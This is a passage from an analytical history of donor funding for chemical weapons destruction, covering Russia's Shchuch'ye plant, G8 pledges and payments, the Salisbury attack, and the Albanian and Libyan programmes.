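| Gorny | 1,120 (blister) | December 2002 to December 2005 | Germany, EU, Finland, Netherlands, Poland | Most of it German: $234 million committed for Gorny and Kambarka together |
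| Kambarka | 6,360 (blister) | December 2005 to 2009 | Germany, EU, Finland, Netherlands, Sweden, Switzerland | Included in the German figure for Gorny |
| Maradykovsky | 6,960 (nerve) | Running by 2007 | Switzerland | Small; Russia paid for most of the plant |
| Leonidovka | 6,960 (nerve) | Running by mid-2009 | Switzerland | Small; Russia paid for most of the plant |
| Shchuch'ye | 5,440 (nerve) | From March 2009 | United States, Canada, Britain and 12 others | United States $1,039 million; Canada $89 million |
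| Pochep | 7,520 (nerve) | From November 2010 | Germany, Switzerland | Germany planned $207 million in 2007 |
| Kizner | 5,640 (nerve) | Expected to start in 2011 | Canada | None in GAO's 2006 count |

The lists of contributors are slightly inconsistent. The G8 named Poland as a donor at Gorny in 2007, 2008 and 2011 but not in 2009 or 2010. The tonnage figures also differ. GAO put Gorny's stock at 1,120 metric tons, while the G8 reported that the plant had destroyed 1,142. These differences are too small to affect the overall picture, but they suggest that nobody kept a single audited account of who had paid for what.

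### Giving money without a treaty

Canada's C$33 million for the railway at Shchuch'ye, paid through Britain, was the largest well-documented case of what became known as piggy-backing. Smaller donors also paid through Britain.

NTI joined the railway project in early 2005. Under an agreement with Canada, it gave $1 million for a bridge over the Miass River, which the line had to cross to carry about 1.9 million shells from the depot to the plant. Canada in turn had an agreement with Britain, which had the treaty with Russia.

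In January 2005 Canada used the arrangement again, signing a second memorandum with Britain that began with C$10 million for an access road, a warning system and communication lines at Shchuch'ye. Canada also planned to buy processing equipment for one of the two buildings where the plant would destroy munitions.

Britain, Norway, the European Union and the Czech Republic shared the cost of about £8 million for substation equipment in Britain's electricity project at the same site, according to the Government of Canada. The Czech share was about $150,000 by Akbulut's account. A contribution that small would probably not have justified separate talks with Moscow.

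Russia also benefited, because it dealt with one government instead of several. Jobs like the bridge or the substation were easy to divide among donors, since each had a fixed purpose and a modest price. But the method depended on a lead donor that already had a treaty, staff and a contractor in place, so it could not have helped at a site where no large donor was working.

It also raised little money. Countries outside the G8 had spent about $375 million on the whole Partnership by 2010, less than 2 per cent of the $20 billion target. They had little say in the Partnership's priorities. Bonnie Jenkins, the American official who chaired the working group in 2012, said that they had until then acted "more like observers than participants".

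### Pledges and payments

The leaders at Kananaskis made a political promise to raise "up to" $20 billion. The promise set no payment dates and did not commit any parliament to vote the money. After five of the ten years, the partners had spent about $7.9 billion, or 41 per cent of what they had pledged, according to the Arms Control Association. Italy had spent about 3 per cent of its pledge and France 14 per cent. Russia had already spent slightly more than the $2 billion it had promised.

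For chemical weapons, Italy had the largest gap. The table compares GAO's count of what donors had committed by April 2006 with the Arms Control Association's rough estimates of what they had spent by 2007.

| Donor | Committed by April 2006 | Spent by 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | $1,039 million | Over $1 billion appropriated, not all of it spent |
| Italy | $440 million | $11 million |
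| Germany | $234 million | Over $200 million |
| Britain | $141 million | $29 million |
| Canada | $89 million | $93 million |
| European Union | $14 million | $22 million |
| Netherlands | $9 million | $11 million |
| France | $7 million | $20 million |
| Switzerland | $7 million | $11 million |

Five donors had spent more than GAO had listed a year earlier, partly because of new commitments and perhaps because of changes in exchange rates. France looks generous in this table only because it had committed so little of its overall pledge to chemical weapons.

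Italy's failure mattered most because Russia was counting on the roughly $400 million it had promised for the plant at Pochep. A dispute over liability delayed the money, and by the time the two governments settled it in 2007, Italy had a budget deficit to deal with. The G8 still listed Italy as a future donor at Pochep in 2008, but dropped it from that list in 2009 and appealed for help at Pochep and Kizner. By 2010 Italy had spent $140 million on the whole Partnership, against a pledge of €1 billion.

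Valery Biryukov, who handled the Partnership at the Russian foreign ministry, complained that the large donors had not met their obligations in full and that aid arrived unpredictably. Natalia Kalinina, of the audit chamber, said that foreigners had pledged $1.65 billion for destroying chemical weapons but paid only $298 million, or 18 per cent. General Valeri Kapashin, the deputy head of the destruction programme, put the amount received at $400 million.

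The donors' own figure was far higher, at $2.1 billion according to the Arms Control Association, which attributed most of the difference to how the money was routed. Donors usually paid their own contractors to work in Russia, while Russian officials counted only money that passed through Russian ministries. Donors' figures therefore include contractors' overheads and foreign salaries, and the Russian figure omits much of what foreign companies built.

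That explanation is probably correct but incomplete, because $2.1 billion seems too high for money spent. The Arms Control Association's estimates for individual donors, including the whole American appropriation, add up to about $1.4 billion, and GAO's list of smaller donors would add less than $10 million. The remaining $700 million or so was probably money that governments had promised but not yet paid. Without the United States, the individual estimates come to about $400 million, the same as Kapashin's figure. The Russian count may therefore have left out most of the American money, though neither official described it that way.

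Each side also had a reason to wait for the other. Russia could not plan construction without knowing when money would arrive. According to a 2004 G8 progress report, several members said their parliaments would not approve larger pledges until they saw more progress and more spending on existing projects. Some also wanted Russia to pay more. Russia and the donors had waited for each other in much the same way over Shchuch'ye in 1999.

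The *2008 Interim Compliance Report* (2008), by the University of Toronto's G8 Research Group, gave France, Italy and Japan failing scores for their efforts to complete the Partnership's priority projects. Germany, Russia and Britain got full marks. Such scores could embarrass a government, but nobody could impose a penalty. Britain's full mark was for the Partnership as a whole, and it had spent only about a fifth of its chemical weapons commitment by 2007. The UK government's *Eighth Annual Report 2010* (2010) still reported progress "towards completing" British commitments.

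The partners spent about $21 billion by 2012, so they nominally met the target, but probably only because Russia spent more than it had pledged. Russia had pledged $2 billion in total, but it was on course to spend $5 billion on chemical weapons between 2002 and 2012 and had put $618 million into dismantling submarines. If the $21 billion includes all of that, the total would have been about $17.4 billion had Russia spent only what it pledged.

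When the G8 extended the Partnership in 2011, it set no new funding figures for individual countries. The United States planned another $10 billion, subject to approval by Congress, and Canada pledged C$367 million for 2013 to 2018. Germany decided to stop making national pledges in advance and to fund projects according to their needs. Germany's approach avoids promising money that never arrives, but it makes planning harder for recipients.

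### How much of the bill foreigners paid

Russia's ability to pay grew greatly during these years. It spent about $16 million on destroying chemical weapons in 2000 and almost $400 million in 2005, and it planned to spend more than $640 million in 2006. The amount planned for 2006 alone equaled about two-thirds of the total that donors other than the United States had committed by then.

In October 2005 the Russian government approved a plan to destroy the whole stockpile by 2012 for 160 billion rubles, or about $5.6 billion. Donors had committed almost $2 billion, so on GAO's figures the foreign share would have been about 36 per cent if every donor paid and the plan's costs did not rise. By 2007 Russia expected the programme to cost $7 billion to $8 billion, and the same commitments would have covered little more than a quarter of that.

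By a rough estimate, foreign donors covered about 26 per cent of the spending from 2002 to 2012. The estimate takes GAO's list of commitments, replaces Italy's $440 million with the $11 million it had spent by 2007, and adds the $207 million that Germany planned for Pochep. This gives about $1.8 billion of foreign money, on top of the $5 billion that Russia expected to spend. The foreign share would be 22 per cent if donors had paid only the roughly $1.4 billion that can be traced up to 2007, and about 31 per cent if all of them had paid in full. The estimate is uncertain because the Russian figure was partly a forecast and some donors gave more after 2007.

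Foreign donors probably paid about a quarter of the cost, and Russia paid the rest. Well over half of the foreign money came from the United States and went to one site, which held 14 per cent of the stockpile. Another large part helped to destroy the blister agent, which made up 19 per cent of the stockpile.

G8 (2010) reported that Russia had destroyed about 18,000 metric tons of agent, or 45 per cent of its stockpile, by December 2009. The German-backed plants had destroyed about 7,500 metric tons of that. Most of the rest must have come from Maradykovsky and Leonidovka, because Shchuch'ye had been running for only nine months. So Russia had probably destroyed more agent in plants it mostly paid for itself than in plants that foreigners had substantially helped to build.

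This lends some support to the view that Russia could have paid more. As early as August 2002, John Wolf, the American assistant secretary of state for nonproliferation, pointed out that Russia was much richer than it had been in 1998, with more than $50 billion "in the bank". If Russia would have built every plant by the late 2000s anyway, the aid sped up destruction and relieved the Russian budget but did not change the final result.

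The Arms Control Association made the opposite case in 2007, arguing that the weapons threatened everyone and that Russia would probably have taken much longer without foreign help, with more risk of theft, accidents and pollution. Gorny is the best evidence for this. It opened when Russia was only beginning to spend substantial sums on destruction, two years after budgeting $16 million for the whole country. Foreign money was probably much less important to Russia's programme by 2006 than it had been in 2002, although without it Russia might still have left the shells at Shchuch'ye until after the larger munitions.

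Russia missed the convention's final deadline of April 2012 despite the aid and the growth in its own spending. It had destroyed about 24,000 of its 40,000 metric tons by that year.

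## 2003–2018: Building and running Shchuch'ye

Construction at Shchuch'ye began in March 2003, after the two-year congressional freeze, and the United States contributed about $1 billion. The plant started operating in 2009, almost three years later than the Defense Department had expected in 1999. It destroyed the nerve agent stored at its depot, but by then the United States had handed most of the project to Russia.

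### How the money reached the builders

Congress approved the CTR money, and the Defense Threat Reduction Agency (DTRA) ran the programme for the Defense Department. The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers managed the contract with Parsons Global Services, an American engineering company, on DTRA's behalf. Parsons hired Russian companies to design and build the plant.

GAO reported in 2006 that Parsons divided the work into small contracts for specific jobs and invited approved companies to bid. Parsons compared the bidders on price, safety record, past performance and quality of work, then reviewed the chosen company's costs and schedule in detail.

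The Russian government drew up the list of companies that could bid, and Parsons and a joint commission of American and Russian officials then examined it. The Americans could ask Moscow to add a company but could not add one themselves.

Congress followed the project closely. By 2006 it had passed 27 laws that dealt with CTR, and the US Code (2011) still required a yearly account of what Russia and other countries had committed to Shchuch'ye.

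The Defense Department's own supervision was weak until 2003. GAO reported in 2005 that two other CTR projects in Russia had failed at a cost of nearly $200 million. One was a $95 million rocket fuel disposal plant that was never used. The office meant to oversee such projects had lacked officials in key posts from 1998 to 2003. After the failures, the department split each project into three phases and required a manager's approval before funding the next phase. Officials also began meeting recipient governments twice a year to review what each side had promised.

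Parsons's accounts were also a problem. In September 2004 the department gave the company about $6.7 million to introduce earned value management, a method for spotting overruns early by comparing the value of finished work with its cost and schedule. In five months of reports, GAO found addition errors that had left out almost $29 million of actual costs. Parsons rated its system "fully implemented" in December 2005. Defense Department officials called it a "management failure" and withheld about $162,000 of the company's fee.

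The United States had hired the contractor and was paying the bills. But in March 2006 its officials could not say what the finished plant would cost, because the accounts were unreliable and no company had offered an acceptable price for the largest remaining contract.

### Which country built what

The site needed about 100 buildings and structures, and the United States paid for all but one. These included Building 101, where machines would drill open the shells, drain the agent and neutralise it, and a separate building for controlling the process. Russia agreed to build the remaining one, a second destruction building called 101A that was nearly identical to Building 101. Russia also remained responsible for the utilities and for improving the town.

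A Defense Department official expected Building 101A to cost Russia $150 million to $175 million. GAO reported in March 2004 that Russia had spent $6 million to $8 million on it by late 2003. Russia had also spent more than $56 million on utilities and more than $31 million on the town. Other donors had put about $65 million into infrastructure, and another $66 million of work, including sewage lines, had no funder. By 2006 Russia had budgeted about $144 million for the site since 2000, roughly one-seventh of the American commitment. Britain, Canada and the Netherlands had also committed money for Building 101A's equipment.

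The American buildings needed Russian utilities to operate. When GAO's staff visited in November 2005, Russia had installed one of the three power lines the plant needed. It had finished a water line in 2004, but the plant and the town shared it, so the plant's use would reduce the town's supply. Russia had also run a gas line through the town but had not kept its promise to connect it to homes, and a local official said most residents could not afford a connection. The Defense Department worried that angry residents might turn against the plant, so it used public outreach offices to explain the project and conduct opinion polls.

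The two governments also disagreed about how much of Russia's stockpile the plant should destroy. In September 2003 Russia agreed to bring all its nerve agent to Shchuch'ye, unless the two sides later agreed otherwise in writing. Congress had wanted a Russian law requiring this. GAO calculated that the plant, running at its full capacity of 1,700 metric tons a year, might not finish until 2027. Russian officials objected to the cost and danger of moving the weapons, most of which were more than 500 miles away.

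In October 2005 Russia adopted a plan with a separate plant at every depot. Shchuch'ye lost even the small shells from Kizner, which GAO in 2004 had still expected it to receive. Shchuch'ye would now destroy about 5,440 metric tons of agent instead of 11,080, so the American cost per ton rose from about $94,000 to $191,000.

### Why the estimate rose

The Defense Department's estimate rose by $289 million, or 39 per cent, between 1999 and 2005.

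| Date of estimate | Cost | Expected date |
|---|---|---|
| April 1999 | About $750 million | Opening in June 2006 |
| Before October 2003 | About $888 million | Opening in September 2008 |
| October 2003 | Over $1 billion | Opening in July 2009 |
| January 2005 | $1.039 billion | Handover to Russia by July 2009 |

Some of the increase was probably inflation. American consumer prices rose by about 17 per cent between 1999 and 2005. If the first estimate made no allowance for inflation, that would have raised it from $750 million to about $880 million, a little under half of the total increase. The first estimate was also little more than a guess, because engineers had not even finished the conceptual design.

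The department gave four reasons for the jump in October 2003: changed site conditions, new requirements, new project risks, and two years without construction money from Congress. It blamed the lack of money on Russia, which had not met the conditions Congress set.

Many of the new requirements came from Russian officials. Builders had to stop work on one building until engineers redesigned it to meet new Russian electrical codes. In November 2005 a new Russian safety regulator carried out a surprise audit and cited Parsons for missing reviews, permits and licences that neither the company nor the Defense Department had known it needed. The two governments' agreement made Russia responsible for obtaining the legal permits, but Parsons still had to deal with the findings and hired consultants to help.

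Defense Department officials told GAO that some Russian requests were justified but that most were attempts to shift cost and risk to the United States. They accepted a request for an extra laboratory, at a cost of $12 million, because the existing plans did not meet the building code or provide enough space. They refused to add a new machine, which would have meant redesigning and retesting the destruction process.

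Visa and tax problems caused smaller expenses and delays. Russia gave most of the project's foreign staff six-month visas, and they had to leave the country to get each new one. One official put the cost of this travel at about $3 million by November 2005. For a period in 2004, no Russian office could approve tax exemptions for imported equipment, which delayed construction by three months.

For most of these costs, Russian officials made the decision and the United States paid, so Russia had little reason to avoid a rule or request that made the plant more expensive.

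### One bidder for Building 101

The first Russian construction company on the project was Magnitostroy. The selectors had cited its technical ability, prices and financial responsibility in 2000 and 2001, and according to American officials the Russian government strongly supported it. In 2005 it emerged that a senior executive had embezzled millions of dollars from the company two years earlier. Magnitostroy could no longer afford enough workers, and it went bankrupt. The control building, which it should have finished by November 2005, was about 36 per cent complete. Parsons took over the job and divided most of the remaining work among Magnitostroy's subcontractors.

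The bankruptcy also left fewer companies to compete for the biggest contract. Magnitostroy had finished the shell of Building 101 on or near schedule, but the building still had no inner walls. The remaining package covered the rest of the building and the installation of the machinery for destroying the shells. Only three companies on the Russian list could handle a job that size, and with Magnitostroy gone, Parsons was left with Spetzstroy and Stroytransgaz.

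Both missed the June 2005 deadline, and neither gave adequate details of cost and schedule. Parsons extended the deadline. In December Stroytransgaz withdrew, and Spetzstroy asked $310 million for work that the Defense Department had budgeted at $71 million. The department paid for an independent analysis, which supported Parsons's original estimate of $56 million. Parsons and the department asked the Russian government to help negotiate a lower price, but the talks failed, and on 2 March 2006 Parsons cancelled the tender.

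The Americans had expected a shortage of bidders. In March 2005 they asked Russia to add companies to the list, and Russia added one small specialist firm. A year later they proposed five companies and Russia accepted three. Parsons reopened the bidding in April 2006.

While the contract remained unsigned, the project was losing more than $3 million a month on salaries, rent and transport. Refusing Spetzstroy's bid was still cheaper, at least at first, because the bid was $239 million over budget, enough to pay for more than six years of delay at $3 million a month. This comparison leaves out the danger of keeping nearly two million shells in storage and the resulting delay to the rest of the site. The Defense Department criticised Parsons for showing a "lack of urgency" over the problem.

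Spetzstroy may have been exploiting its position as the last bidder for a building that the Americans badly needed, and the independent analysis supports that explanation. But the $56 million estimate may also have been too low for the conditions at Shchuch'ye. Arms Control Today's *Progress or Problems at CW Destruction Site?*, written after a Senate hearing in April 2007, reported that all the bids had come in much higher than estimated, even though the list of companies was longer by then.

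### Handing the contracts to Russia

By the time of the hearing the plant was about half complete. Sam Nunn told senators that on a recent visit he had seen holes in the roof and buildings slowly sinking into the wet ground. The administration had not requested more money for 2008.

GAO recommended in 2006 that Parsons check its whole budget and schedule against the remaining work. According to GAO, the resulting review found that finishing the plant under the existing system could cost $300 million more than planned. Russian officials said they could finish it faster and for less, and the Defense Department decided to let them try.

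Under an arrangement signed in November 2007, Russia's Federal Agency for Industry took over hiring subcontractors. The Defense Department became the paying agent, and Parsons's role shrank to checking the quality of the work. Russia agreed to pay any cost above the $1.0392 billion that the United States had already promised.

The cap gave Russia a reason to control costs. Before the arrangement, the extra laboratory cost Russia nothing. Afterwards, if Russia's requests or inflated bids from Russian companies pushed the total past the limit, Russia would have to pay the excess. Russia could also deal with these problems more easily than Parsons could, because it controlled the list of companies, the visas and the permits.

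The Americans gave up some control in return. Senator Elizabeth Dole asked at the hearing whether the Defense Department had cut back its work on testing the plant and training the Russian operators. Joseph Benkert, a department official, replied that the agreement would keep American oversight and that his colleagues would watch closely. Outside experts doubted that Russia would cover a shortfall. The department still had some leverage because it could check each piece of work before paying for it. Its managers and Parsons kept using the repaired accounting system for these checks, although the new arrangement no longer required it.

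GAO credited the arrangement with saving about $300 million. The United States certainly saved money, but some of the cost may have moved to Russia. The cap worked partly because Russia had become richer. In 1999, when Russia could not pay its share of the nuclear store at Mayak, the same offer would probably have left a half-built plant.

### Opening and operation

The plant began destroying sarin-filled rocket warheads on 5 March 2009. Arnaudo's *CW Destruction Site Begins Operation* reported that the Russian building, 101A, started first, using much of the equipment intended for the American-funded Building 101, which Russian companies were still finishing. The United States had cut its funding for the project to $1 million a year in 2008 and 2009.

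Donors and Russian ministers attended a formal opening on 29 May. Senator Richard Lugar recalled that nine years earlier a Russian major had shown him that an 85-millimetre chemical shell could fit inside a briefcase, according to The Moscow Times' *Facility to Destroy Chemical Weapons Opens*.

The American commitment covered design, construction, equipment, training and start-up, but not operation. Russia had to pay to run the plant while the financial crisis was forcing cuts in its budget. In February 2009 General Valeri Kapashin, by then head of the destruction programme, said that its funds would fall by 3 to 15 per cent, and that a deeper cut would make Russia break its treaty commitments.

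If Shchuch'ye cost $100,000 a day to run, a tenth as much as the American plant that cost $1 million a day, more than six years of operation would have cost over $220 million. The United States paid for technical and procurement advice until July 2013. Its budget for chemical weapons destruction in all countries was no more than $12 million a year between 2010 and 2012, so that budget can have covered little of the running cost.

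OPCW inspectors stayed at the plant around the clock while it was operating, as OPCW (2009) announced at the opening. Russia was supposed to reimburse the OPCW for them, but OPCW officials told GAO in 2004 that the organisation recovered only about two-thirds of its expenses for inspecting destruction plants. If that was also true at Shchuch'ye, other countries were helping to pay for verification there through their OPCW dues, in addition to funding destruction.

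Reimbursements could also arrive late. When late dues and reimbursements left the OPCW short of money in 2001 and 2002, it cut inspections of the commercial chemical industry, because the convention requires a continuous presence at working destruction plants. It carried out only 75 of 132 planned industry inspections in 2001 and 85 of 132 in 2002. GAO considered some of those commercial sites a greater proliferation risk than the military ones.

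The design for Shchuch'ye included a second step after neutralisation, mixing the waste with bitumen, which Russia considered unnecessary. In 2003 Russian officials argued that a chemical weapon counted as destroyed once the agent had been neutralised, and that nobody needed to process or inspect the liquid afterwards. Other OPCW members held to the convention's requirement that destruction be essentially irreversible. The bitumen step allowed inspectors to follow the agent to a form that met the convention's definition of destruction.

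The plant finished in 2015, having destroyed about 5,450 metric tons of agent, all of its depot's declared stock. It averaged just over 800 metric tons a year, about half the 1,700 that GAO had quoted as its capacity. A Congressional Research Service report from November 2015 also credits it with destroying the stocks of four other depots. That must be a mistake, because those depots had their own plants and the tonnage matches Shchuch'ye's stock alone.

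The United States had originally hoped that Russia would copy the Shchuch'ye design. That happened at least in part, since the CTR programme gave technical support and design advice to the plant at Kizner, which held the same kind of shells and opened in late 2013. But the plants at Maradykovsky and Leonidovka were running before Shchuch'ye, so Russia had not needed the American example to start destroying nerve agent.

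### The end of American aid

A 1992 "umbrella agreement" set the legal terms for American aid work in Russia, including who was liable if something went wrong. It was due to expire in June 2013. In mid-2012 the United States sent Russia a draft extension with most of the same terms.

The original agreement dated from a time when Russia had neither the money nor the political will to secure its weapons alone. By 2012 Russia could pay for many of the projects itself, and its officials no longer wanted American contractors inside sensitive military sites, even if that meant losing American funding. In October 2012 they indicated that they would let the agreement lapse, and it expired on 17 June 2013.

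The two governments had signed a replacement three days earlier, under an existing agreement that European donors used for nuclear clean-up in Russia. The replacement covered nuclear security but excluded the Russian defence ministry and the destruction of chemical weapons. American aid for destroying Russian chemical weapons therefore ended, apart from some advice on Kizner that continued into 2014. Late that year Russia also refused further help securing its weapons-grade uranium and plutonium.

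The American aid ended before Russia had finished destroying its stockpile. The destruction plant at Kizner, where some of the most portable weapons were stored, had not yet opened. Russia completed the work anyway, which suggests that by 2013 it was willing to pay to destroy even the weapons it had once left to foreigners. The episode also shows how little leverage donors have over a government that no longer needs their money. Access to the sites had been a condition of the aid, so Russia could end that access by giving up the aid.

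### The declared stockpile is gone

Russia destroyed its last declared chemical weapons at Kizner on 27 September 2017, and the OPCW confirmed it the same day. The total had been 39,967 metric tons, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Celebrating a milestone* (2017). Russia finished more than five years after the 2012 deadline but before the 2020 date set by the OPCW's most recent extension.

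*Russia Destroys Last Chemical Weapons* (Arms Control Today, 2017) reported that the OPCW had verified the destruction of 96.3 per cent of the world's declared stockpiles. The United States, which had paid for Shchuch'ye, did not finish destroying its own declared weapons until July 2023.

The donors had achieved their main aim, which was to make it impossible to steal a nerve agent shell from the depot at Shchuch'ye. There is no public evidence that anyone stole one while the plant was being planned and built.

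### Salisbury and what the money could not buy

On 4 March 2018, five months after the OPCW's announcement, Sergei Skripal and his daughter Yulia collapsed in Salisbury, England. Skripal was a former Russian military intelligence officer who had spied for Britain. Both survived. British scientists identified the poison as a Novichok, one of a group of nerve agents that Soviet chemists developed from the 1970s. In April the OPCW confirmed the identification and reported that the substance was very pure, but did not say who had made it. Dawn Sturgess, who lived nearby, died in July after a discarded perfume bottle exposed her to the same agent.

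The British government concluded that Russia was responsible and later charged two men it described as Russian military intelligence officers. Russia's declared stockpile had included no Novichok, so if the British conclusion is right, Russia had either kept some or made more.

The Salisbury attack was strong evidence that Russia had kept the ability to make a chemical weapon and the willingness to use one, after foreign governments had spent well over $1 billion helping it to disarm. It did not prove that Russia had a large hidden arsenal, because the attack needed only a tiny amount of agent, which a small laboratory could have produced.

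In 2001, two years before construction began at Shchuch'ye, a State Department assessment found Russia's declaration of its weapons, production and development sites incomplete, according to GAO's 2004 report. The department also thought Russia might know of a new generation of agents that could get around the convention and perhaps defeat Western detection equipment.

The money at Shchuch'ye paid for a good deal of checking, but only of declared weapons. The donors' contractors and the OPCW's inspectors could have noticed if Russia had delivered fewer shells than it declared, if a shell's contents didn't match its label, or if the plant had failed to destroy the agent. They had no right to search an undeclared laboratory hundreds of miles away, and they could not have learned of it from anything that came through the plant. Doubling the spending on the plant would not have changed this.

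One condition of the American aid, that Russia fully disclose its stockpile, was aimed at hidden weapons. President George W. Bush waived it in 2003, and Congress made the waiver power permanent in 2006. The two-year freeze suggests that insisting on disclosure would not have made Russia reveal more, since Congress withheld the money and the State Department still considered the declaration incomplete. Refusing to pay would also have left the shells at Shchuch'ye in their sheds for longer.

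The convention has a separate procedure for undeclared weapons, called a "challenge inspection". Any member can ask the OPCW to visit a suspect site at short notice, whether or not the state has declared the site. No member had requested one by the time of the Salisbury attack. A request must name a specific site, and the government making it may have to reveal how it knows about the site. Lack of money was not what prevented an inspection, since donors could have paid for one.

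Russia denied any part in the poisoning. It said it had never had a programme called Novichok, suggested that the agent could have come from Britain or another Western country, and complained that Britain would not share its samples. In April 2018 the OPCW's Executive Council rejected a Russian proposal for a joint investigation. President Vladimir Putin also said Russia had no such agents, because it had destroyed all its chemical weapons under international supervision. The OPCW, which did the supervising, had covered only the weapons that Russia declared.

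## 2004–2017: Albania and Libya

In 2004 the United States began paying to destroy Albania's chemical weapons, which contained about 16 metric tons of agent. Albania was too poor to do the job alone. In 2006 the United States offered to pay three-quarters of the cost of destroying Libya's stockpile of about 24 metric tons of agent. Libya, which had oil money, signed a contract but withdrew six months later.

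### Albania's forgotten bunker

Albania ratified the convention in 1994 but declared no chemical weapons until March 2003. According to the Arms Control Association's *Albania to Receive Nunn-Lugar Assistance*, the government claimed it had found them while searching the country for weapons that the former communist regime had hidden. The regime had probably imported them in the 1980s, and photographs from Senator Richard Lugar's office showed Chinese labels on the canisters.

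In *Qafëmollë* (2013), an Arms Control Wonk blog post about the storage site, Jeffrey Lewis mentions that Matthew Tompkins has questioned whether the Albanian government really discovered the weapons. If it had known about them all along, it had been breaking its duty to declare them since 1997. Donors would still have had good reason to pay, because punishing a late declaration would encourage other governments to stay silent.

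The United States worried that someone would steal the weapons. Looters had emptied Albanian army depots during the unrest of 1997, and Lugar pointed to violence and extremism in the region. Another American programme had already paid for a fence and cameras at the site. In October 2004 President George W. Bush authorised CTR money for Albania, the first such funding for a country outside the former Soviet Union. Lugar expected the work to cost about $20 million over two years.

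StrategyPage, a military news site, reported in *NBC Weapons* (2004) that Albania lacked the resources to pay. Albania's OPCW dues also suggest this, because dues reflect what each member can afford. Albania owed €4,152 for 2007 out of a total of €68.6 million, according to the OPCW's report on its income and spending, *Поступления и расходы ОЗХО за финансовый год до 30 июня 2007 года* (2007).

The Defense Threat Reduction Agency hired Eisenmann, a German company, to supply a mobile incinerator, and URS, an American company, to manage the project. The project fell behind schedule in 2006. According to an American diplomatic cable published by Scoop, a New Zealand news site, Albania and the Defense Department decided to ship the incinerator that summer and finish testing it on site, to make up time and avoid the cost of more tests in Germany.

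Destruction ran from 1 February to 11 July 2007. Albania missed its 29 April deadline by ten weeks, becoming the first state to miss a final deadline under the convention. Kelle reports that Albania had not asked for an extension, because only the members' annual conference could grant one and it would not meet again until after the work was finished. The Executive Council instead found Albania in "technical non-compliance" and told it to put the matter right.

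Albania became the first country to destroy its whole declared stockpile, 16,678 kilograms of agent, according to the OPCW's *Albania the First Country to Destroy All Its Chemical Weapons* (2007). Most of the named agents were blister agents such as mustard and lewisite. The OPCW thanked Greece, Italy, Switzerland and the United States, but the United States paid for nearly all of the work. Lewis quotes Robert Mikulak, an American diplomat, as putting the American contribution at over $45 million. That was more than twice the first estimate, and about $2.7 million per metric ton. In *Statement by Ambassador Roland Bimo* (2007), Albania's ambassador called the American assistance "critical".

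### The waste and the inspection bill

Albania had agreed to take the hazardous waste from the incinerator. Its defence ministry planned to build a storage facility for it with help from the European Union, but the EU cancelled the project after local residents objected. The waste stayed on the concrete slab where the incinerator had stood, in containers that began to leak. A firm that the United States hired in late 2007 or early 2008 found that salts of arsenic, lead and mercury were escaping and that contaminated water had reached the ground. It repacked everything into 20 shipping containers, which the firm expected to last about 20 years. A satellite image from August 2013 showed them still on the slab.

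The $45 million therefore did not cover the whole cost of disposing of the stockpile, because somebody still had to store or treat the waste permanently. Lewis argued that donors are good at the parts of disarmament that matter to their own security and often leave a mess behind. He was writing while governments were looking for a country to take Syria's chemicals, and he thought Albania's experience was a reason to refuse. ANSA's *Albania* (2016) reported that the army still kept 150 tons of chemicals at the same base. It described them as a legacy of the Cold War, so they may not include the waste.

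Albania's 2003 declaration also turned out to be incomplete. The government was cooperative, but it had overlooked or left out a small stock of agents, including sarin, in an army laboratory in Tirana. In late 2011 it told the US State Department that it had found them. Soldiers had reportedly used the agents to train with detection equipment. An American team destroyed the 11 agents in two weeks in July 2012, according to *Technical Report on Albania Mission Documents Chem Demil Expertise* (2014) by ECBC, the US Army laboratory that did the work.

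Albania also had to reimburse the OPCW for its inspectors. By 30 June 2007, eleven days before destruction ended, the OPCW had billed Albania €382,821 and received €193,517. The unpaid half was all invoiced that year, so Albania was not far behind on its payments. The accounts credit the payments to Albania and do not show whether a donor supplied the money.

The inspection bill was about $517,000, which was 92 times Albania's yearly dues but only a little over 1 per cent of what the United States spent on destruction. A donor already paying for the incinerator could have covered it easily. The Executive Council could also have waived the charge, but the invoices show that it did not waive all of it.

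### Why Libya cancelled its contract

Muammar Gaddafi, Libya's ruler, renounced nuclear, chemical and biological weapons in December 2003, after secret talks with the United States and Britain. Libya joined the convention soon afterwards. In March 2004 it declared about 23 tons of mustard agent, made at a plant in Rabta between 1980 and 1990, and thousands of unfilled munitions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Disarming Libya*. It also had about 1,300 metric tons of precursors, the chemicals used to make such agents.

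In December 2006 Libya and the United States signed a contract under which the United States would pay $45 million towards destruction and Libya about $15 million. Libya gave notice in May 2007, and the contract ended on 14 June. As Bollfrass reported in *Libya Backs Out of CW Destruction Agreement*, the State Department said Libya had objected to the terms on liability, cost-sharing and what would happen to the equipment afterwards. The two sides had discussed whether the United States would give or sell the plant to Libya, or remove it when the work was done. The department said it had been flexible on liability and equipment, but did not say this about cost.

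Libya could easily have afforded its share. It was exporting more than a million barrels of oil a day in 2007, at roughly $70 a barrel, so $15 million equaled at most about five hours of exports. By withdrawing, it gave up $45 million and took on the whole cost. A government that objected only to the price would probably not have done that unless it expected to do the job for less than $15 million. Another American official told Bollfrass that money did not seem to be the deciding issue and that Libya found US government involvement too cumbersome.

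The American offer covered the gap as long as Libya would spend $15 million of its own. The deal still failed because it also required Libya to accept legal risk and a foreign government's role in a military programme. A larger American share would not have removed those objections. Giving Libya the plant might have removed one of them, and a used destruction plant in the desert was probably worth little to the United States.

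Libya was also slow to pay for inspections. By mid-2007 the OPCW had billed it €264,241 and received €14,124, about 5 per cent. Some of the unpaid invoices dated from 2004. Libya had paid its regular dues for 2006 in full, so it had the money and a way to pay the OPCW. Albania, with far less money, had paid half of a larger bill.

### Why small stockpiles cost so much per ton

Under the American offer, destroying Libya's mustard would have cost nearly as much per ton as destroying Albania's agents. Both figures are more than ten times the cost per ton of destroying the nerve agent at Shchuch'ye.

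| Project | Agent (metric tons) | Cost counted | Cost per metric ton |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shchuch'ye | 5,440 | $1,039 million (American commitment) | $191,000 |
| Albania | 16.7 | Over $45 million (American contribution) | $2.7 million |
| Libya | 23.6 | About $60 million (both shares of the 2006 contract) | $2.5 million |

The main reason is that much of the cost does not depend on the amount of agent. Somebody has to design and test the incinerator, train a crew, set up a laboratory and monitor the air, whether the stockpile is 16 tons or 160. In Albania the ECBC team worked more than 52,000 hours and analysed more than 5,000 samples, or about 300 per ton of agent.

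Suppose a project has a fixed cost F, plus a cost v for each of its T tons:

C = F + vT

A line through the figures for Albania and Shchuch'ye gives a fixed cost F of about $42 million and a cost per ton v of about $183,000. By this estimate, Albania's 16.7 tons added only about $3 million to the fixed cost. The same line gives about $46 million for Libya, but the contract was for $60 million, possibly because the site was in a remote desert.

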